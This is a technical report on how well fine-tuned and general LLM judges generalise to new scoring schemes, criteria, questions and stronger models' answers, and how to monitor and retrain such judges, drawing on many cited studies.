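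The best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone, because the best judges tend to make the same mistakes. Letting judges debate made them less accurate.

Laddha and colleagues also had the models score open-ended answers from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, with a Spearman correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. They conclude that checking correctness and scoring quality require different abilities. However, the MT-Bench correlations are with scores from two larger models, not human ratings. On SummEval, which has human scores for 1,600 summaries, Phi-4 came first with 0.52 and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 0.48. The MT-Bench result may therefore show mainly that reasoning models score conversations more like the two larger models do, which makes it weak evidence that Phi-4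 is a poor judge of quality.

In a test relevant to giving an untrained model a rubric, Laddha and colleagues added instructions such as being lenient and giving partial credit. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 dropped from 86.8% to 76.6%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 barely changed. They describe Qwen as robust, which is fair when each solution is either right or wrong. But a rubric judge should change its verdicts when the standard changes, and this test can't show whether Qwen would.

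The need for training therefore depends on the task. If the retailer has a correct answer for every question, an untrained model of about 4 billion parameters is a sensible first choice. The case for training is stronger when the judge scores open-ended replies against a rubric, since training raised Mistral 7B's correlation with human scores on FLASK from 0.377 to 0.545. But Mistral 7B is several years old, and a current model of the same size may need less training. The retailer should test one on its own rubric and a few hundred human-scored replies before paying to train a judge. The retailer could also turn the rubric into yes-or-no questions for a model that answers without writing reasons, as *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) does.

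## Performance on unfamiliar scoring schemes and criteria

Suppose the retailer has trained a judge to choose the more helpful of two replies. The retailer may later want a score for each reply, which is a new scoring scheme, or a verdict on whether a reply could damage the brand, which is a new criterion. If the judge generates text, the retailer can rewrite its prompt, but the judge was not trained for the new task.

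### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues tested four judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare two answers, Prometheus only to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The table shows agreement with the labels on the three test sets of answer pairs, and the Pearson correlation with the labels on Prometheus's test set.

| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's scores |
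|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |
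| *Source of the labels* | GPT-4 | people | people | GPT-4 |

Prometheus did best on its own test, ahead of GPT-4, and worst on every set of pairs. For the pairs, Huang and colleagues asked it to read two answers and return two scores, which it had never done in training. Random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would be right about 33% of the time, so a result of 24.6% probably means that many outputs were false ties or unusable. Prometheus did much better when it graded each answer separately and the answer with the higher score was chosen. It still reached only 54.2% on JudgeLM's pairs, perhaps because two answers often get the same score on a five-point scale.

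JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare pairs of answers, also did worse when scoring single answers. Their correlations were about 0.4, well below GPT-3.5's 0.636. Auto-J, which was trained on both schemes, reached 0.614.

Huang and colleagues write that all four judges did best on their own schemes. This is a fair description of how they handled scoring schemes, but being tested on their own data gave them less of an advantage. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own pairs, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM. When the format was familiar, Prometheus again did as well on new rubrics as on ones it had seen before.

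The source of the labels affects the comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's pairs, so GPT-4's score of 84.2% on them partly reflects agreement with its own labels. Prometheus's test favours Prometheus, because GPT-4 wrote the test answers in the same way as the training answers. On the two human-labelled sets, GPT-4 beat Auto-J by only 3.6 and 3.3 points.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on two-turn conversations from MT-Bench. The specialised judges, which had trained on single exchanges, scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Prometheus graded each conversation separately this time and came second of the four, at 53.2%. This suggests that being asked for two scores at once caused much of its failure on the pairs.

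In the cross-tests, the specialised judges did worse than GPT-4 on unfamiliar schemes. This doesn't show that fine-tuning made them worse, because Huang and colleagues didn't test the models that the judges started from. Small models from 2023 may have been poor at these tasks to begin with.

### Polished wrong answers

A judge can also do well on familiar pairs by relying on style. LLMBar tests for this with pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer usually looks better. For example, if a customer asks for a one-sentence answer about returning shoes, the correct reply might be a plain sentence and the wrong one three warm, well-organised paragraphs about exchanges.

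The table combines results from Huang and colleagues with results from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which tested other models on the same benchmark. The last column shows the average across the four adversarial sets. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Tested by | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | Huang | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | Huang | 59.0% | 26.7% |
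| Auto-J, 13 billion | Huang | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Prometheus, 7 billion | Huang | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| DeBERTa encoder, fine-tuned | Huang | 62.0% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4 | Huang | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Park | 80.5% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | Park | 75.0% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on preferences | Park | 81.5% | 63.7% |
| The same, with OffsetBias data | Park | 86.5% | 76.3% |
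| GPT-4o, prompted | Park | 96.5% | 79.0% |

All four specialised judges scored far below chance on the adversarial pairs, so they usually chose the polished wrong answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent, wordy text also come to prefer it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeBERTa encoder doesn't write text and also scored below chance.

Park and colleagues blame the training data. In most preference collections, GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred answers, so a judge can learn to reward GPT-4's style. To reverse this pattern, they created 8,504 pairs in which the wrong answer is polished and usually comes from GPT-4.

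Their results show that fine-tuning doesn't have to cause this bias. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B also scored below chance without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning Llama on 268,000 ordinary preference examples raised its score by 19 points. Adding the special pairs to the training data brought its score close to GPT-4o's.

However, part of that last gain came from data that closely resembled the test. Park and colleagues made about a third of their pairs with a method adapted from one of LLMBar's adversarial sets. Their data raised accuracy on that set from 73.4% to 91.8%, but raised it only from 59.6% to 60.6% on another adversarial set. They also warn that training on counterexamples alone can teach the opposite bias, so developers should combine them with other preference data.

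### Following a changed instruction

Huang and colleagues next asked the judges to assess one quality at a time. On three sets of answers that might contain made-up facts, GPT-4 was right 72% to 84.5% of the time, Auto-J 53% to 63% and Prometheus 44.5% to 51%. When they went back to the judges' original prompts, which lacked instructions for the particular quality, most scores hardly changed. They concluded that the judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

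One of their own results contradicts this. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers, Auto-J scored 86.9% with a prompt that asked about safety and 71.8% with its original prompt. The 15-point difference means Auto-J did use the new criterion, at least when choosing between two answers.

The evidence is stronger for JudgeLM and PandaLM. When the prompt told them to give reasons before the verdict, both kept their usual format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.2% to 41.1%. But worked examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on those pairs, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this problem isn't limited to fine-tuned judges.

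### Are fine-tuned judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which can sort one kind of input and do little else. To test this, they trained three models on each of the four judges' data sets. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with an added layer that computed the verdict directly, and the third was a DeBERTa encoder about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna.

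| Model | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing the verdict | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, computing the verdict | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa encoder | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

The encoder nearly matched the larger models on three of the four tests. It did badly on Auto-J's pairs, probably because it reads at most 512 tokens and many of those pairs are longer.

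The three models also gave very similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Some similarity is inevitable when judges learn from the same labels. If two judges' scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the labels and their errors are unrelated, then:

expected correlation between the judges = r₁ × r₂

For the text-writing Vicuna and the encoder, this formula gives 0.826 × 0.835, or about 0.69, far below the actual 0.95, so the two models must make many of the same errors. For Vicuna and GPT-4, it gives 0.61, close to the actual 0.63, so those two share few errors. Together, these results are good evidence that very different models learned the same tendencies from the training data.

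The comparison is weaker evidence that the larger model lost its other abilities, because each model took only the test that matched its training data. The small encoder's success shows that the test doesn't require a large model, but a fine-tuned Vicuna might still do things the encoder can't. The encoder also reached 0.813 on rubrics absent from training, so even a classifier can apply a new criterion when the format stays the same.

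Later judges have kept their general abilities. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for judging and found that it performed about as well as the ordinary chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that its judges beat ordinary Qwen 2.5 models on some general tests. Both results are evidence that training a model as a judge need not ruin its general abilities, but neither shows that a judge will follow a new rubric.

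The age of the starting model matters too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested six fine-tuned judges on pairs of answers of similar quality, and five gave more consistent verdicts than their starting models when the order of the answers changed. Yet Qwen 3 4B, which had not been fine-tuned for judging, was more consistent than all six, with conflicting verdicts on 38.8% of pairs compared with 44.0% for the most consistent fine-tuned judge. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but a team using an older specialised judge should check whether a newer general model of the same size performs better.

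Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge can't be a general replacement for GPT-4, and they propose passing GPT-4 the cases in which the judge is least confident. Their evidence supports both points for the judges of 2023.

### Changing only the scoring scheme

A better test would change the scoring scheme, keep the criterion the same and include the untrained model. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on judges of images in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on six tasks to answer yes or no about one image at a time. They then asked it which of two images was safer or better matched a text.

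One version learned only from the correct labels, while the other learned by reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts.

| Version | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Match with text, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Trained on labels | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
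| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

Training on labels produced the best safety judge for single images, but that judge did far worse than the untrained model when given two images. This result confirms Huang and colleagues' main concern in a much newer model, and here the training clearly caused the decline. A retailer that tested such a judge only on familiar cases would pick the version that fails when the scoring scheme changes.

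Reinforcement learning avoided the problem, and most of the improvement in safety carried over to the new scheme. It barely helped with matching images to text. The version trained this way also reasoned before answering, so the experiment can't show whether the reward or the written reasoning made the difference.

Some developers now train judges directly for unfamiliar scoring schemes and criteria. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to follow rubrics and to reach the same verdict whether it scores answers separately or compares them.

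General-purpose judges also have trouble when the scoring scheme changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that GPT-5's separate scores for two answers matched its direct choice between them on 77.7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, but on 41.5% when one model had written all the answers. Tied scores may explain part of that drop. Anyone who changes the scoring scheme should therefore validate the judge again, even a large one.

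### Custom criteria

In March 2026, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* compared five specialised models with an untrained Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers wrote their own definitions of eight criteria, including harmful behaviour, personal information, damage to a brand and truthfulness. Prometheus 2 judged all eight, but the other four models were safety filters and judged only the six that concern unwanted content.

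All five specialised models had lower average F1 scores than Qwen. ShieldGemma, Google's safety filter, did about as well as random guessing, even though one of the two versions tested has 27 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 applied some of the custom criteria but did poorly on brand damage. Prometheus 2, which is designed to accept custom criteria, beat Qwen only on personal information.

IBM's Granite Guardian, the best of the specialised models, beat Qwen on four of the six criteria within its intended use. A specialised filter can therefore be the better choice when the user's criterion is close to one it was trained on, even if its average over all criteria is worse.

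The comparison also favoured Qwen. The researchers had already tried 30 general models on part of the same data, and Qwen 2.5 7B was the only one with 8 billion parameters or fewer that passed. The specialised models therefore lost to the small general model that suited these data best, but might have beaten a typical one. The test had only 534 items, including just 34 for one criterion, and one person labelled them all. Prometheus 2 had to give yes-or-no verdicts, which it hadn't been trained to do, and may have lacked the reference answers it relies on.

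Training on a wider range of criteria can help a judge handle new ones. In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to compare answers on dozens of separate criteria, then tested it on new tasks. On text tasks with human labels, it was right 79.0% of the time on familiar criteria and 78.3% on new ones. The model it started from scored about 50% on both, and GPT-4o scored 84.0% and 83.2%. The judge was therefore almost as accurate on new criteria as on familiar ones, though it stayed about five points behind GPT-4o. It always chose between two answers, so the results don't show whether it could handle an unfamiliar scoring scheme.

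High accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is using the criterion, because an answer that meets the criterion is often good in other ways too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this more directly by reversing the meaning of the rubric for 1,000 medical conversations while keeping the answers the same. A judge that used the rubric should have reversed every verdict, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. The retailer could run the same check on any rubric judge in an afternoon, without labelling any replies.

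### JudgePanel

JudgePanel, from August 2026, is the strongest counterexample among recent small judges. Qian and colleagues had several large models judge pairs of chatbot answers, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions in which the verdict matched the human label, and trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to write similar discussions on its own. They then improved it with reinforcement learning.

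They compared it with four general models and eight specialised judges on four benchmarks. The table shows a selection. PPE, the one benchmark not described so far, contains human preferences in several languages.

| Judge | Kind | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | general | 57.7% | 78.8% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| JudgeLRM, 7 billion | specialised | 55.8% | 76.3% | 66.5% | 37.8% |
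| CompassJudger-2, 7 billion | specialised | 63.4% | 89.2% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Skywork-Critic, 70 billion | specialised | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion | general | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| JudgePanel, 14 billion | specialised | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |
| JudgePanel, adapted | specialised | 77.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% |

The eight earlier specialised judges had no consistent advantage over general-purpose models. JudgeLRM did slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B on three of the four benchmarks, even though it started from a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. CompassJudger-2 beat the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B on all four. None of the eight judges beat the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on JudgeBench, RM-Bench or PPE. Three narrowly beat it on RewardBench, which is now a poor guide to quality.

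JudgePanel beat every model in the comparison before any adaptation. Its training helped, since the untrained Qwen 3 14B scored 86.2% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RM-Bench. Training the same model on the labels alone raised those scores to only 87.8% and 76.3%, so most of the improvement came from the discussions and the reinforcement learning.

The last row needs more caution because it describes four slightly different judges, each prepared for its own test, while the competing models had no such preparation. For each benchmark, Qian and colleagues collected 200 to 500 labelled pairs from related data sets and used them to train a separate adapter. Where a data set had only correct answers, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the wrong ones. The panel then discussed the pairs, and the researchers kept those it judged correctly. They don't name the related data sets, so it is hard to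 tell how unfamiliar the tests still were.

Adaptation added between 1.1 and 3.5 points, so JudgePanel's lead over these competitors doesn't depend on it. But the competitors didn't include the strongest judges available. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model scored higher than the unadapted JudgePanel on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RM-Bench in Nandakishore's test, and GPT-6 has done far better on JudgeBench. All four benchmarks also require the judge to pick the better of two answers. JudgePanel's results are good evidence that a small judge can handle unfamiliar questions, but they don't show that it can handle a new scoring scheme or a custom rubric.

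### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree largely because some tests kept the criterion used in training and others changed it. The dedicated SEAHORSE model appeared to beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was tested on exactly the question it had been trained to answer. BERT-as-a-Judge stayed accurate on unseen tasks, but those tasks still required it to match an answer to a reference. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard did much worse when they had to apply definitions that someone else had written.

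The judges also differ in how much in-domain data they used. The SEAHORSE model had tens of thousands of labels, while JudgePanel's adapters needed only a few hundred pairs. Park and colleagues got large gains on LLMBar from a few thousand pairs partly modelled on the benchmark's design. A test is no longer fully unfamiliar to a judge trained on such examples, so that judge's result isn't comparable with the result of a judge that has seen none.

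Broader training seems to help a judge, but only with the features that varied in the training data. Auto-J was trained on two scoring schemes and handled both, and UFEval was trained on many criteria and handled new ones. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) trained judges of 8 and 20 billion parameters on many tasks and subjects, and reports that the smaller one competes with larger specialised judges. Wu and colleagues' label-trained judge was trained on six tasks, but all of them used single images, and it failed when given two. A retailer that expects its scoring scheme to change should therefore include several schemes in the training data, since adding topics probably won't be enough.

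The source of the test labels can reverse a ranking. On text tasks with familiar criteria, UFEval beat Claude 3.5 by 7.1 points when GPT-4o supplied the labels, but lost by 4.0 points when people supplied them. The human labels are the fairer test because GPT-4o also labelled most of UFEval's training data.

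## Performance on new questions and newer models' answers

A judge can also become less accurate even when its task stays the same. Suppose the retailer trains a judge on replies from its 2024 chatbot, then replaces the chatbot with a better one. The judge still has to decide whether each reply is correct, but the new chatbot makes fewer and different mistakes. Customers' questions also change as the retailer adds products and policies.

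### BLEURT and improving translation systems

Sellam and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 under the name "quality drift". Translation systems improve, so a judge trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. To simulate the drift, they sorted translations from WMT 2017 into ten equal bins, with the worst in bin 1 and the best in bin 10. They then sampled from bin B with these probabilities:

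probability of use in training = 1 / B^α

probability of use in testing = 1 / (11 − B)^α

The skew factor α controls the size of the drift and has no effect at 0. At 3, the most extreme setting, about 84% of the training translations come from the worst bin and 84% of the test translations come from the best.

Every metric agreed less with the human raters as the test translations improved. This included BLEU, which has no training data to go out of date. Agreement probably fell because good translations get similar ratings, which makes them harder to rank.

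Skewing the training data did further damage, though BLEURT's synthetic training stage helped a great deal. Without that stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at an α of 1 and below BLEU at 1.5. With it, BLEURT stayed ahead of both until α reached 3. The skew also shrank the training set, from 5,344 translations to about 640 at the extreme setting, so some of the damage probably came from having less data.

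### Separating questions from answers

Singh and colleagues ran a cleaner test on pairwise judges. They describe a judge's input as coming from two distributions:

X = Q × R × R

The judge receives a question drawn from a distribution Q and two answers drawn from a distribution R. New products and policies change Q, and a new chatbot changes R. Changing one distribution at a time shows how much each affects the judge's performance.

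Nine open models answered two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, with 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, with 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. The four weaker models solved 17 to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems on a single attempt, and the five stronger ones solved 42 to 50%. The stronger models are mostly newer, but two of them came out a month before the newest weaker one, so the groups differ more clearly in ability than in age.

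Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. Because the weaker and stronger test sets used the same questions, any difference in accuracy between them comes from the answers.

The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each training pair, and the known answer showed which were correct. Singh and colleagues compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on correct and incorrect ones, and both together.

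### How much accuracy the judges lost

Call a judge trained on weaker models' answers "old" and one trained on stronger models' answers "new". If A(judge, answers) is the judge's accuracy on a set of answers, the main measures are:

future-proofing = A(old, stronger) − A(old, weaker)

refresh advantage = A(new, stronger) − A(old, stronger)

backward compatibility = A(new, weaker) − A(old, weaker)

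compatibility shift = A(new, weaker) − A(new, stronger)

The table shows the DeepScaleR results on questions not used in training. Accuracy here means consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both answer orders.

| Judge | Old, weaker answers | Old, stronger answers | New, stronger answers | New, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
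| Llama 8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama 8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

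All nine old judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger answers instead raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 pairs per test, each accuracy figure could be off by about two points either way, so the smallest changes mean little, although the direction was the same in every case.

On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning, the old judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining raised their scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points. A judge may therefore go out of date faster on some subjects than on others.

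Outdated judges still outperformed untrained ones. On the stronger DeepScaleR answers, they beat the models they were trained from by 6 to 28 points, so a retailer that can't retrain its judge straight away has little reason to stop using it.

### Harder answers or outdated training

A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a judge's training is out of date. The models with no judge training also did worse on the stronger answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

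The retrained judge helps to separate the two causes. The old judge's loss can be split into a part that remains after retraining and a part that retraining removes:

A(old, weaker) − A(old, stronger) = [A(old, weaker) − A(new, stronger)] + [A(new, stronger) − A(old, stronger)]

The Llama judge trained with SFT loses 4.15 points, falling from 46.06% to 41.91%. Retraining raises its score to 42.21%, which recovers only 0.30 points and leaves a loss of 3.85. Harder answers therefore seem to explain nearly all of the original loss.

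The Mistral judge trained with both methods lost more, falling 6.20 points from 71.41% to 65.21%. Its retrained version scores 71.14%, recovering 5.93 of those points, so most of the loss came from outdated training.

The split is only a rough guide. The Ministral judge trained with both methods lost only 3.5 points but gained 7.6 from retraining. The retrained judge also did 2.1 points better on the weaker answers, so the stronger models' answers seem to have been better training material in general. What counts as "harder" also depends on the training method, since the same Llama model regained its whole loss when trained with both methods.

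### Judging older answers

The retailer may want to compare its new chatbot with last year's, so a retrained judge also has to grade older answers. On the weaker answers, the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges on DeepScaleR, and between 0.2 points lower and 1.4 points higher on MMLU-Pro. A retrained judge can therefore replace the old one with little loss of performance on older answers.

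Eight of the nine new judges did better on the stronger answers than on the weaker ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The untrained models had done worse on the stronger answers, so familiarity with a type of answer can more than make up for the difficulty of judging it.

### Updating the old judge instead of starting again

Singh and colleagues also trained the old DPO judges further on the stronger models' answers, which took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge. They conclude that the updated judges adapt well to both kinds of answer, but the raw accuracies support this only weakly.

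| Judge | Stronger: old | Stronger: updated | Stronger: new | Weaker: old | Weaker: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 68.6% | 66.8% |

Updating clearly helped only the Llama judge. For the other two, the performance gap between weaker and stronger answers narrowed mainly because the judges got worse on the weaker ones. All three updated judges scored 3.6 to 4.3 points below the new judges on the stronger answers. Updating might work better with longer training or a mixture of old and new answers, but these results favour training a new judge.

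### New questions

Singh and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on questions absent from training with their accuracy on new answers to the training questions. On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 judges were less accurate on the unseen questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, the drops were 1.2 to 4.5 points.

The untrained models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so difficulty does not explain the trained judges' lower accuracy on unseen questions. The trained judges had probably learned something about the answers to the training questions. The new Mistral judge trained with both methods had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, but it was also the best judge on the stronger models' answers to unseen questions. A company that tests its judge on questions from the training data could therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on new questions by about ten points.

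### Limits of the evidence

Every pair in this study had one correct and one incorrect answer, so the results may not apply to apologies, where a newer chatbot's replies might differ in tone rather than correctness. The selection also favoured questions of moderate difficulty, because the study included a model's answers to a question only if the model got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts.

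The study's main measures compare trained judges with one another. Its raw results include the starting models before they were trained as judges, but no large prompted judge such as GPT-4o, so it can't show whether a general-purpose judge's performance would have held up better over time.

### Whether large prompted judges decline too

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that had not been trained as judges, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each model marked answers from all 15 as correct or incorrect, one at a time and without a reference answer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once to measure how often judges caught errors.

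Nearly all the judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. On mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen 3 32B. Judges accepted most correct answers throughout, and a slightly larger share of those from stronger models.

Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more obvious mistakes, such as contradictions or basic arithmetic errors. A stronger model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole answer looks sound.

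This can make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose the retailer's old chatbot gets 10,000 of 100,000 replies wrong, and its new one gets 5,000 wrong. At the two rates above, the judge would catch 6,800 of the old chatbot's errors and 850 of the new one's. Errors would appear to have fallen by a factor of eight when they had only halved.

The judges rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. A reference answer reduces this risk. It may also help with answers from unfamiliar models, since BERT-as-a-Judge, which always receives a reference answer, lost at most 3 points on answers from model families excluded from its training.

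Using a bigger judge didn't solve the problem. As the judged models became stronger, GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 both missed more errors, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage. These judges are now old, and current ones should catch more. But the decline probably depends on how capable the judge is relative to the model it judges, and both keep improving. A retailer with a prompted judge can switch to a newer model without collecting new training data, but it still has to validate the replacement.

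A judge can stay accurate when the answers change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a judge on 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model while reinforcement learning was changing the model's answers. The judge scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one about 96% of the time. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the model didn't learn to exploit it. This is encouraging, but 100 steps of training change a small model's answers far less than switching to a much stronger model would.

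### Checking a judge in use

The retailer needs human labels on recent replies to find out whether its judge still grades them accurately. Relabelling old replies won't help, because results on a fixed set of labelled answers can change only if the judge does. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this principle to detect changes in a judge by having the current judge regularly rescore an "anchor set" of human-labelled answers. In Li's tests, this method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 runs.

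An anchor set is useful for a judge behind a provider's API, but a frozen judge on the retailer's own machines will keep giving the anchors the same scores, however badly it grades the new chatbot's replies. The retailer should therefore keep a small anchor set to check for changes in the judge's software or model, and label a fresh set of replies whenever it changes the chatbot.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how one team does this every week. People label about 300 explanations, including some the judge passed, sent for revision and dropped. The sample favours newer catalogue items, where problems are most likely. It must include passed items because a stronger model's errors tend to be those the judge accepts. Throughout a large online test, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement, so the team never had to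 adjust it. But the human reviewers found recurring problems that did not show up in the agreement figures and that required changes to the rubrics.

A weekly sample of 300 labels is too small to detect a modest fall in the judge's accuracy within one week. If the judge is 85% accurate, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900 labels before the change and 900 after it, and each set takes three weeks to collect at that rate. Most of the losses that Singh and colleagues measured were smaller than 5 points.

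Running a significance test every time a new result arrives is common, but it creates false alarms. When Li simulated this practice at the 5% level, it raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a bet that the judge has changed. In its simplest form, the stake starts at 1, and each new result multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge has not changed. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the retailer checks.

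The retailer can watch for some warning signs without labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of scores, the rejection rate and disagreement between judges. The retailer can use these measures to decide when to collect labels, but not to identify what has gone wrong. For example, the rejection rate could fall suddenly because the chatbot has improved or because the judge is missing more errors.

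### When to retrain

The natural time to check whether a judge still agrees with experts is when a new chatbot is released. In *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which covers a recommendation system, experts label recent outputs at each major version update, and the judge is fine-tuned again if its agreement with them has fallen substantially.

Falling accuracy alone is a poor reason to retrain, as the Llama judge trained with SFT shows. The retailer should first train a trial judge on some of the new labels, then compare it with the old judge on the remaining labels, using only questions that neither has seen. If the trial judge is clearly better, retraining is worthwhile. If both do badly, the retailer probably needs a stronger judge or reference answers.

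Labels from a large model are cheaper, but that model may miss the same subtle errors. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem because they had a known answer to every question. For open-ended replies, the retailer will need people to check at least some of the labels.

Methods from reinforcement learning can reduce the labelling needed, because they were developed for a similar problem: as a chatbot trains, its answers become less like the ones its reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the original labels but gives more weight to answers that the current chatbot is more likely to write. Doing this every few updates was enough to improve results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting can't supply examples of mistakes that the original chatbot never made. *Aligning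 LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model using unlabelled answers from the latest chatbot. This sped up training in a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse.

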